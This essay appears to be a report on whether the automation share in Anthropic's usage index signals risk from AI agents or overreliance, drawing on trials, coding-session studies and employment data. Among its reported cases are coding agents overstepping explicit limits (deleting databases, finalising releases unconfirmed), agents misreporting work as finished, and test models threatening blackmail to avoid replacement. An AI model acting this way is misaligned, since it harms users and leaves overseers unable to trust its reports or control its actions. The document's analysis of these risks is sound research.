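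Even when the user makes the decision, the agent may have determined it in practice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If each choice had two options and the agent's preference had no effect, the expected figure would be about 50%.

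The analysts weren't necessarily wrong to defer to the agent, since such judgement calls often have more than one reasonable answer. But a classifier reading the transcript could attribute each choice to the analyst who approved it. The 70% figure for planning may therefore overstate how much of the planning comes from users, although one trial with 50 analysts isn't enough to estimate by how much.

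### Mistakes in both directions

Anyone who uses the directive label to find unattended actions will wrongly flag harmless conversations, such as most requests for translations, poems and emails that the user reads before sending. They will also miss dangerous actions in sessions where the user and the AI worked closely together.

The directive label could be statistically informative and still often flag interactions without an unattended consequential action and miss interactions with one. Suppose that 200 of a million interactions contain such an action, with 120 among the 400,000 directive interactions and 80 among the other 600,000. A directive interaction is then 2.25 times as likely as another to contain one, but 99.97% of directive interactions don't, and the label misses 40% of the interactions that do. These figures are invented, because nobody has published the real ones.

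Real coding sessions provide evidence of harm during collaboration. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. Human experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

In most episodes (90.5%), the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage to the code or a wider system that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project.

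In every one of these episodes, a person was following the work closely enough to object, though sometimes only after the damage. Many of the sessions would probably count as task iteration because the developer kept correcting the agent. Others might count as feedback loops if the developer mostly reported errors, which would add to the automation share but not the directive share.

In about a tenth of the episodes, the agent also did something beyond the request, such as changing code when the user had only asked a question about it. The index's classifier could reasonably label such a session as learning, since the user wanted an explanation, and the unrequested change would then count toward the augmentation share.

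These findings can't show whether collaboration is more or less dangerous than delegation. Tang and colleagues could find a problem only if a developer complained about it in the conversation, so damage done while nobody was watching is largely missing from their data. The developers had also made their records public, and may be unusual in other ways. The count of 11 is uncertain because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample.

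A comparison of two types of coding tool suggests that delegation may change the kind of harm more than the amount. Developers tend to collaborate closely with agents in code editors and to hand broader tasks to agents run from a command line. Tang and colleagues found fewer episodes per user message on the command line (0.051) than in editors (0.132). But when agents did damage, it affected systems outside the project in 7.8% of command-line cases and 1.6% of editor cases. Delegation may not be the cause, because the types of agent and task also differed. Developers who watch less closely may also notice fewer problems.

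Researchers could test the label with *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset that includes the full record of each agent's tool calls as well as the conversation. They could classify the conversations with Anthropic's five-mode prompt, then count the consequential actions in the tool calls for each mode. In most *SWE-chat* sessions, the agent writes either all of the code or none of it. The labels for sessions in which it wrote all of the code would show how often a person continued to direct the agent.

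### Could people check the work later?

An agent that seems unsupervised may have a human reviewer who doesn't appear in the data. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility for API customers. If a company's agent proposes a code change overnight and an engineer approves it in the morning, the tool calls don't show the engineer's approval, even though the change doesn't take effect without it. Similarly, a tool called "send email" might only place a draft in a queue. Both cases would make the estimates of unattended action too high.

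Some evidence suggests that people or later steps filter out much of what coding agents produce. In *SWE-chat*, Tang and colleagues found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version that developers saved. The agent may have rewritten some of the rest itself, so this figure does not measure human review. Still, writing code and putting it into use are separate steps, and a person can intervene between them.

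Reviewing agents' work afterwards becomes harder as they produce more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents' work.

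Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most companies, so these figures are better evidence of where review could become difficult than of typical practice today. Reviewers also don't need to read everything, because automated tests can catch many coding errors and reviewers can concentrate on the few actions that would be hard to reverse. But a reviewer who relies on the agent's own summary could be misled. In 22.6% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues identified, the agent had misreported its work, often by claiming that something was finished when it wasn't.

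An engineer can reject a proposed code change the next morning, but a manager who reads a customer email the morning after it was sent can't stop it. Later review can therefore stop actions that wait for approval, but not those that take effect at once. To distinguish these cases, usage data would need to record whether an action was waiting for someone's approval, which neither the directive label nor the AI autonomy score does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses separate measures for how much of the company's own research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents' actions.

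## Does more delegation show sound trust or overreliance?

A rise in the delegation share could reflect either sound trust or overreliance, because the share doesn't show whether people were right to hand the work over. Long-standing users seem to delegate with some care, but other studies find people accepting work they haven't examined, or learning less when an AI does the work for them.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguished sound trust from overreliance long before chatbots. In a 1997 paper on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described overreliance as a form of misuse, in which people fail to monitor a machine properly or follow it when they should have decided differently. They used the term disuse for the opposite mistake of neglecting automation that would have helped.

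In a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they could lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See used "resolution" to mean how finely trust follows differences in capability. If an AI is better at translation than at tax, someone who trusts it with translation but not with tax has better resolution than someone who trusts it moderately with everything.

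### One share, two success rates

Suppose two firms use the same AI and each have 1,000 tasks. Half are translations, which the AI gets right 95% of the time, and half are tax calculations, which it gets right 5% of the time. The first firm delegates all 500 translations and does the tax calculations itself. The second delegates whatever tasks arrive on busy days, which are 250 of each kind. Both firms have a delegation share of 50%, but the AI succeeds at 95% of what the first firm delegates and only 50% of what the second does.

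The harm also depends on how much of the work people check. If a check always finds a failure, and people choose at random which results to check, the outcomes are:

| Firm | Delegated tasks | AI failures | Results checked | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 25 | 20% | 20 |
| Second | 500 | 250 | 20% | 200 |
| Second, checking more | 500 | 250 | 96% | 10 |

The second firm chooses its tasks badly, but with enough checking it lets through fewer failures than the first. Interpreting the delegation share therefore requires both a success rate and a checking rate.

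Skipping checks can be sound trust or overreliance, depending on how often the AI fails and how long an uncaught failure takes to fix. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, checking the AI's work takes 10, and fixing an uncaught failure takes 100. If the AI succeeds 95% of the time, a firm that checks spends an average of 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 13 minutes per task, including the time a person spends redoing failed tasks. A firm that doesn't check spends 0.05 × 100 = 5 minutes, so skipping the checks is right. At a 50% success rate, the averages are 40 minutes with checks and 50 without, so skipping them is wrong. If an uncaught failure took 1,000 minutes to fix, the firm should check every task at either success rate.

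### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

People who have used Claude Code for 750 sessions let it run without manual approval about twice as often as newer users. But Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents found that more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Experienced users interrupt Claude more often than new users do. If they had stopped paying attention, interruptions should have become rarer. For a typical four-turn session, the per-turn rates imply a 19% chance of at least one interruption for new users and 31% for experienced users, assuming turns are independent. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

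However, many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users corrected Claude or supplied missing technical context, and in another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. If the mix of reasons is the same at every level of experience, new users step in with corrections or context in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%.

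The rise in interruptions could even disappear if they were counted per action instead of per turn. Prompts from task experts led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. If experience with Claude Code lengthened turns in the same proportion, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75, even though the rate per turn almost doubled. This is only an illustration, because knowing a subject is different from knowing the tool.

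The published interruption rates also combine turns with and without automatic approval, so they don't show which turns people interrupt. Suppose experienced users approve automatically in 40% of turns and interrupt 2% of those, but interrupt 14% of the rest. The overall rate would still be about 9%, even though users would be supervising Claude less in the turns where it has more freedom.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The study's figures on experience, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

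Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input however the user approaches supervision. It also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run and test the code. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so trust that is well calibrated in programming may not be well calibrated in those fields.

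Figures from Anthropic's staff come closer to measuring delegation and success together. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This pattern would fit calibrated trust, since people have less reason to step in when the AI fails less often. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure covers sessions in general. Anthropic's employees may also know the tool's weaknesses better than most users do.

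The June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions provides further support, because the more expert users, who set off the longest chains of actions, were also better at getting a working result. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28–33%, after adjusting for the type and value of the work and other factors. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else.

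This finding is partly circular, though, because Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts, using signs such as what users asked it to verify and who corrected whom. Users may look more expert when a session goes smoothly.

In August 2026, Anthropic began changing the default for most Claude Code subscribers from user approval of each action to automated checks, so delegation can now rise without any change in users' trust.

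### Long-standing users delegate less in chat

Anthropic's earlier hypothesis that experienced users would automate more was a natural guess, because people who know what a tool can do should be more willing to leave it alone. The February 2026 data from Claude.ai pointed the other way, and Business Data Solutions reproduces the comparison:

| | Joined less than six months ago | Joined at least six months ago |
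|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Successful conversations | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| AI autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.40 |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* gives the same 8.7-point gap in directive use. The success rates also fit Anthropic's statement that long-standing users have a 10% higher success rate, since 73.1 is 9.6% more than 66.7.

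Differences in tasks explain only part of the gap in success between long-standing and newer users. In a simple regression, Anthropic found that long-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, and about 4 points after further adjustments for model, type of use and country.

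One explanation is that people learn when a single request is enough and when they need to go back and forth, which would mean their trust is becoming better calibrated with experience. But the success rate covers all of a group's conversations, so long-standing users might do better because they iterate more or because they write better directive requests. Claude also judges success from the transcript, which may favour iteration because the transcript includes corrections made to a faulty draft in the chat but not those the user makes later in a word processor.

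The autonomy scores are almost identical, so long-standing users left Claude about as many decisions even though they made far fewer directive requests. Their lower directive share is therefore weak evidence that they trust Claude less.

The comparison also doesn't show that anyone changed, because it leaves out people who signed up and then stopped using Claude, which creates survivorship bias. Suppose 100 people join. Half mostly delegate and succeed 60% of the time, and the other half mostly iterate and succeed 75% of the time. Within six months, 30 of the delegators and 10 of the iterators leave. Delegators now make up a third of the group instead of half, and the average success rate has risen from 67.5% to 70%. Long-standing users would appear to have learned to delegate less and succeed more, even though none of them had changed.

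Early joiners may also have been different from the start (a cohort effect). Many were probably programmers, who are used to testing and revising their work. Anthropic's adjustments rule out the simplest version, in which early joiners bring easier tasks, but can't remove differences in patience or skill that the records don't show.

More experienced users delegate more in Claude Code and less in chat. Calibrated trust could explain both patterns if people let an agent run when tests will catch its errors and stay involved when they have to judge a text themselves. But the two products have different users, and neither study follows the same people across both.

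There is better evidence that people distinguish between tasks when they choose a model. Among paying Claude.ai users, 55% of computer and mathematical tasks went to Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, compared with 45% of educational tasks. On the API, Opus's share rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 in the hourly wage associated with a task, about twice as steeply as in chat. This looks like good resolution in Lee and See's sense, although price and usage limits also give people a reason to save Opus for valuable work. Choosing a stronger model is also weak evidence of whether people check its output.

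### Accepting work without examining it

People question Claude's work less when it produces an artifact, but they put more effort into the request. In its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic found that they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, 14.5 points more likely to specify a format and 13.4 points more likely to give examples.

Anthropic suggests that people may question polished work less because it looks finished, which would be overreliance. But it also points out that some artifacts depend more on appearance than on facts. A designer who doesn't fact-check a page layout, for example, has done nothing wrong. Anthropic adds that people may test an app or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat. To show overreliance, it would need to know how often the unexamined work contained errors that a reasonable check would have found.

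Approval rates have the same weakness. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they evidently do examine some of what they are asked to approve. The much higher approval rate for permission prompts could be appropriate if nearly all the requests were harmless. Suppose three of every 100 requests are bad. A user who rejects exactly those three has the same 97% approval rate as one who rejects three at random and so approves, on average, 97% of the bad ones.

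*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers on whether they approved code they did not fully understand. Those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they did. It is unclear which causes which, because code that is hard to understand would also make monitoring more demanding.

The same developers said what would lead them to give agents more autonomy. Reliability came up in 66% of the responses, and requests for firm limits, visible activity or reversible actions came up in 59%. These conditions suggest that the developers' trust isn't blind. Lee and See distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A tired developer can rely on an agent too much without trusting it, so a rising delegation share could reflect fatigue as well as sound or blind trust.

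Experiments can show overreliance more clearly because the researchers know the right answer. In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some management consultants access to GPT-4 for a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong. Consultants with the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. The AI improved consultants' work on tasks that suited it. Their trust had poor resolution, since many followed the AI on a problem where they would have done better alone.

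People can also rely too much on an AI's judgement without handing it any work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the AI might lead users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. In Anthropic's example, someone in a troubled relationship asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If the AI simply confirms the suspicion, the user may form a distorted view of the partner.

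*Who's in Charge?* reports severe disempowerment potential in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 of the 1.5 million sampled. Rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. These figures describe risk visible in the transcripts, not confirmed harm.

The index's classifier would probably label the question about the partner as learning, which counts towards augmentation, because the user wants to understand something. If more people came to depend on Claude for this kind of judgement, the automation share could fall while overreliance grew.

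### Does delegation stop people learning?

Overreliance can get worse if people lose the skills they need to check an AI's work. Contractor and Reyes examined part of this concern by randomly assigning students access to AI and then testing everyone without it.

Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, compared with an average of 50.0% without AI. Their unaided essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations. Access to AI therefore didn't harm learning on average, at least when everyone had the same time to study.

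The benefit seems to depend on how students used the AI. Those who worked with it mainly asked for explanations, and their scores stayed above those of the group without AI. Those who had it write for them produced better essays at first, but this advantage did not last. Contractor and Reyes explain this with a model in which AI tutoring makes reading and searching more productive, while having AI write the essay removes part of the incentive to learn, because the student no longer needs to understand the topic to submit good work.

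Random assignment supports the finding about access, but not the comparison between types of user. The few students who chose to hand over the writing may have cared less about the topic to begin with.

Evidence from the workplace is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. They also cite a 2026 study by David Autor and colleagues, who found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The senior lawyers may have improved because they knew enough to judge the drafts and learn from them. If so, the same increase in delegation could be harmless for experts but harm beginners, who have the most to learn.

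These experiments mostly concern learning something new. An experienced accountant who delegates bookkeeping for five years risks losing a skill they already have, which a one-week follow-up can't measure.

### What heavy delegators report

Anthropic linked survey responses to the usage of about 9,700 people and found that those who delegated more did not report learning less. Of the respondents, 68% said they learned more with AI, and this figure was roughly the same at every level of automation. In addition, 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable, and this view was more common among people with higher automation shares.

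Heavy delegators were more optimistic about all six aspects of work that Anthropic asked about, including meaning, autonomy and human interaction, with the largest differences for pay and finding a job. Enthusiasm for AI could cause both the delegation and the optimism. The results hardly changed when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude.ai, but that is only a rough measure of enthusiasm, since new users can be very keen.

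People who delegated more also thought that AI could do more of their work. Anthropic offers two explanations, which match the two readings of the delegation share. Handing over whole tasks may teach people what AI can do, in which case their confidence is based on experience. Or people who already believe AI is capable may be more willing to delegate, whether or not that belief is correct.

Respondents with at least 15 years of work experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than respondents in their first year of work did, by about 10 percentage points. Experienced workers may be better at noticing errors in AI answers, which would mean that newcomers trust AI too much. But experienced workers' jobs also tend to involve more judgement and management, so both groups could be right about their own work.

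Self-reports can't settle whether delegation erodes skills, as Anthropic acknowledges. The questions about learning and the value of skills don't measure what people have lost. An accountant might learn a great deal about pensions from Claude and find clients willing to pay for that knowledge, yet forget how to reconcile a ledger and not notice until Claude was unavailable.

People can sometimes judge accurately how AI affects their learning. At the end of their experiment, Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate AI's effect on their test scores. Students who had been allowed to use AI came close to the measured effect on average, while those without it overestimated how much it would have helped them. But they were judging a single session, just after two tests. Someone who has delegated for months without ever working unaided has much less evidence on which to base an estimate.

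Selection could also hide a loss of skill. If people who notice their skills slipping start doing more of the work themselves, they leave the group of heavy delegators. The people who remain would report few problems even if delegation had harmed many of those who cut back.

### What data would tell the two apart?

The most useful figures would be success and checking rates for delegated and collaborative work on the same task. If people mostly delegate tasks where the AI usually succeeds, and check more where it often fails, that is evidence of calibrated trust. If they delegate and check at the same rates on every task, their trust has poor resolution, even if the overall success rate is high. Someone other than Claude should judge at least a sample of results, because Claude may miss its own mistakes.

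Following the same people over time would separate learning from survivorship and cohort effects. Analysts would need to include people who later stopped using the product and distinguish those who chose automatic approval from those who kept the default. They could then see whether people who delegate more than they did a year earlier also get more usable work, or just check less of it.

The release of a new model offers a natural test of whether users' trust is calibrated. Suppose the model raises the success rate for translations from 80% to 95% but leaves tax calculations at 60%. Users with calibrated trust should soon delegate more translations and about the same amount of tax work. If they delegate more of both, they have become more confident in the AI at a task where it hasn't improved. A model that gets worse at a task would be an even stronger test, because people who check the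 results should notice and delegate less of it.

Measuring skill loss requires testing people without AI. A company could ask volunteers to do a familiar task unaided every few months, and randomly assign some of them to keep doing part of their usual work without AI. If the others' unaided work got worse by comparison, delegation would be the likely cause. Random assignment matters because people who choose to delegate may already differ in skill.

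Outside researchers could do some of this with existing records. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three external institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage through Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio. A similar study could compare success across collaboration modes within the same task. Because chat records don't show what users checked after they closed the chat, researchers would also have to ask a sample of users what they did with the result, and preferably examine the result themselves.

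## Has the share predicted anything so far?

Economists have used the automation and augmentation labels to identify occupations where young people's employment has weakened. The overall automation share has been less useful as a warning about agents. It fell on Claude.ai between August 2025 and February 2026, while agents were spreading quickly. Some of the best-known cases of harm from agents also happened before Anthropic published the figures showing the share rising.

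### Employment of young workers

Handa and colleagues designed the index to give early notice of economic change, so employment is the fairest first test. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to track US employment by age and occupation. It found a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than augment it.

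In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Since November 2022, employment of 22–25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

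Successive versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19%, but the 19% can't be compared directly with the earlier two. Those come from regressions that adjust for events at each firm, while the 19% is a simple comparison of headcounts. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the update, puts the shortfall on the simple measure at 15% in July 2025, so it grew by 4 points to 19% in 11 months.

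Those headline figures rest on estimates of what AI could do in each occupation. To compare automation with augmentation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the index. They calculated what percentage of the Claude conversations linked to each occupation were labeled automation and what percentage were labeled augmentation. They then ranked occupations on each measure and compared employment. Young people's employment had declined in the occupations with the highest automation shares, but in those with the highest augmentation shares it had grown faster than in most other occupations.

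Occupations with a lot of automation also tend to use Claude more, so a single regression includes automation, augmentation and overall use. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between occupations one standard deviation apart on each label. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Age | Automation, March 2025 release | Augmentation, March 2025 release | Automation, later releases | Augmentation, later releases |
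|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −8.4* | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | −4.1* | −0.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −0.8 | +2.4* |

The later releases agree with the earlier ones even though they used different classifiers and included API traffic. The labels therefore seem to capture a real difference between occupations, despite any errors they contain.

That is not the same as predicting the decline, because most of the 43-month period that the regression covers had passed before anyone measured the automation share. The March 2025 release describes conversations from February and March 2025, 27 months into the period. A test of prediction would rank occupations by the March 2025 labels and look only at employment after that date.

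The regression also compares occupations with one another rather than following the overall share over time. From July 2025 to June 2026, the employment gap for young workers widened from 15% to 19%. Over roughly the first half of that period, the automation share on Claude.ai fell from 49% to 44%. Someone who relied on the overall share would have expected the pressure on young workers to ease.

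There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth shrank from 18 to 9 points. That adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. The exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT appeared, although by November 2022 they had only fallen back to where they were before the boom.

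Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind that in the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In July 2026, when the latest unemployment rate was 4.2%, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, said he saw no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Fortune, 2026). However, SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

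### Observed exposure

Anthropic has built its own measure of job risk from the labels. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) described it as part of an early-warning system for white-collar job losses. The measure, which Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory introduced in March 2026, is called observed exposure. It estimates how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude:

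1. A task can count only if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast, alone or with added software.
2. It must also appear often enough in work-related Claude traffic.
3. Automated use counts in full, and augmented use counts half.
4. The scores for an occupation's tasks are averaged, with more weight on tasks that take up more of the working day.

Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the day on a task that people fully automate with Claude, 30% on one they only do collaboratively with it, and 20% on one that never appears in the data. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 65%. Computer programmers scored highest in the actual data, at 75%, and 30% of workers scored zero.

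Observed exposure depends mainly on how widely people use Claude across tasks, and less on the automation share. If the weights apply in proportion, a task with an automation share of *a* scores 0.5 + 0.5*a*. A rise in the share from 41% to 49%, as on Claude.ai up to August 2025, would raise a task's score from 0.705 to 0.745, or by less than 6%. When people start using Claude for a task, its score jumps from 0 to at least 0.5.

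Giving augmentation half weight is also a judgement, and the employment data do not clearly support it. In the regression by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, augmentation was not significantly related to employment among young people and was positively related to employment among workers in their forties. If that pattern is right, a measure of the risk of losing work should give augmentation little or no weight.

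So far, observed exposure has had limited success as a predictor. Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with US government projections for 2024 to 2034 and found that 10 more points of exposure went with 0.6 points less projected growth. This shows only that the measure agrees with another forecast, and they point out that past government forecasts improved little on extending existing trends.

Actual outcomes are less clear. Unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had not risen detectably relative to workers with no exposure. The data could have revealed a difference of about 1 percentage point. The rate at which people aged 22–25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, but this was barely statistically significant. Young people who don't get these jobs may stay in their current jobs or return to education, so a fall in hiring might not raise unemployment.

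### Did the share rise before agents spread?

To be useful for judging agentic risk, the overall share has to work as a signal over time, and so far it has done this poorly. The share rose until August 2025, while agents were also becoming more independent, but then fell as agents spread. There is no comparable reading for the months with some of the fastest recorded growth.

| Period | Automation share on Claude.ai | Agent activity |
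|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to August 2025 | Up from 41% to 49% | Longest run of actions without human input in Claude Code at Anthropic: 9.8 in February, 21.2 in August |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | Down from 49% to 44% | Longest Claude Code turns almost double between October and January |
| After February 2026 | No comparable figure | Agent hours at Anthropic pass employees' hours in March; interactive agents alone reach six times employees' hours by August |

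The evidence for the first period comes from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of the company's own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and examined their Claude Code records. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of published notes on the study, lists the run lengths and adds that human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1. So employees were giving the agent longer jobs while the public's chat use became more directive. Of all the periods, this one best supports a link between the two trends, but each series has only a start and an end point, so we can't tell which moved first.

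The second period is harder to reconcile with an early warning, because the chat share fell by 5 points while agent use grew. Turns got longer, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. People who used Claude Code were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it. Stein's download data also showed a rising share of tool use that changed something outside the agent. A reliable signal should have risen before or during this growth. Part of the reason it fell may be that coding was moving out of chat, so the spread of agents could itself have pushed the share down.

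The definition of agent hours differs between the March and August figures. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic worked more hours than employees for the first time in March 2026. A Chinese-language account of the same study (Wallstreetcn, 2026) explains that the March figure includes both agents running on their own and those that employees direct. The August figure from Wilmers and colleagues, six agent hours per employee hour, includes only the agents that employees direct. In March, those agents worked at most about one hour per employee hour, so their hours grew at least sixfold relative to employees' in five months.

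However, agent hours don't measure unattended work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. If the six hours include that waiting, only 1.2 of them were active work. Waiting can also be a sign of supervision, since an agent isn't acting while it waits for an answer. But people with many agents waiting have a reason to answer quickly, and one employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

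Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator of how AI will change work elsewhere. But Anthropic sells the agents its staff use, so other companies may follow more slowly or differently.

Estimates of what agents can do rose throughout. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate for the best models was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is a doubling every 4.2 months, although METR had switched to harder tasks by the end. METR estimated the recent pace at a doubling every 3.6 months.

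At the average rate, time horizons would have grown about 2.7-fold between August 2025 and February 2026, while the automation share fell. The fall in the share therefore did not signal a pause in what agents could do, although time horizons measure ability in tests, not how much work people hand over or how closely they watch.

### What incident counts can show

A full test also needs a dated record of incidents, because agents can spread without causing harm. The best-known public counts cover all kinds of AI. Editors of the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. That increase came before the first large index sample, so the automation share could not have predicted it. The total also includes deepfakes, faulty chatbots and other harms that did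 not involve agents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news articles. It also records hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. Automation lets the monitor cover a lot of news, but makes it depend heavily on what journalists choose to write about. If newspapers write more about AI agents, the count can rise even if agents cause no more harm than before.

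Both counts also leave out harm that nobody noticed or made public, and people may miss more of it when they supervise agents less closely. Closer supervision can therefore raise the number of reported incidents.

Even an accurate count of incidents should be compared with the amount of use. Suppose agents cause 20 recorded incidents in one period and 60 in a later one, while their hours of work grow sixfold. The public faces more harm because incidents have tripled, but the rate per hour of agent work has halved. A delegation share might relate to the total, the hourly rate or neither, so people who use it as a warning should say in advance which one they expect it to predict.

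Test results should be counted separately from real-world incidents. In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers acted as email agents inside fictional companies. Some threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. Tests like these can reveal a danger before it causes harm, but their results depend on when researchers choose to run them and how hard they push the model. An increase in alarming results may only mean that more people are testing.

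### Cases from 2025

Three well-known cases give a rough check on timing, although they are too few to measure a trend. In July 2025, a software investor reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. He had been building an application with the agent over several days of conversation. The index would probably have labelled much of that exchange as task iteration, so the harm came from work that counts towards augmentation.

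In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. The following month it detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers succeeded in a few cases.

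The idea that delegation creates danger fits these two campaigns much better than it fits the Replit case. But the automation share did not predict any of the three cases. Anthropic did not publish its August figures until mid-September, and its earlier figures still showed more augmentation than automation.

The date assigned to such a case also depends on which event one counts. Anthropic detected the spying campaign in September but disclosed it in November. The share could look like a successful warning on a chart that used the disclosure date, two months after the August figures came out, but not on one that used the date of the attack.

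### Four readings and rare events

There are only four comparable readings of the automation share on Claude.ai: 41%, 49%, 45% and 44%. With four points, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. A misleading correlation would also be easy to find, because almost every measure of agent activity has risen.

Take an imaginary measure of agent activity that rises by the same amount every month. Its correlation with the automation share depends almost entirely on how one treats individual readings:

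| Readings used | Correlation with a steadily rising measure |
|---|---|
| All four | +0.42 |
| All four, with August labelled by Sonnet 3.7 (45%) | +0.79 |
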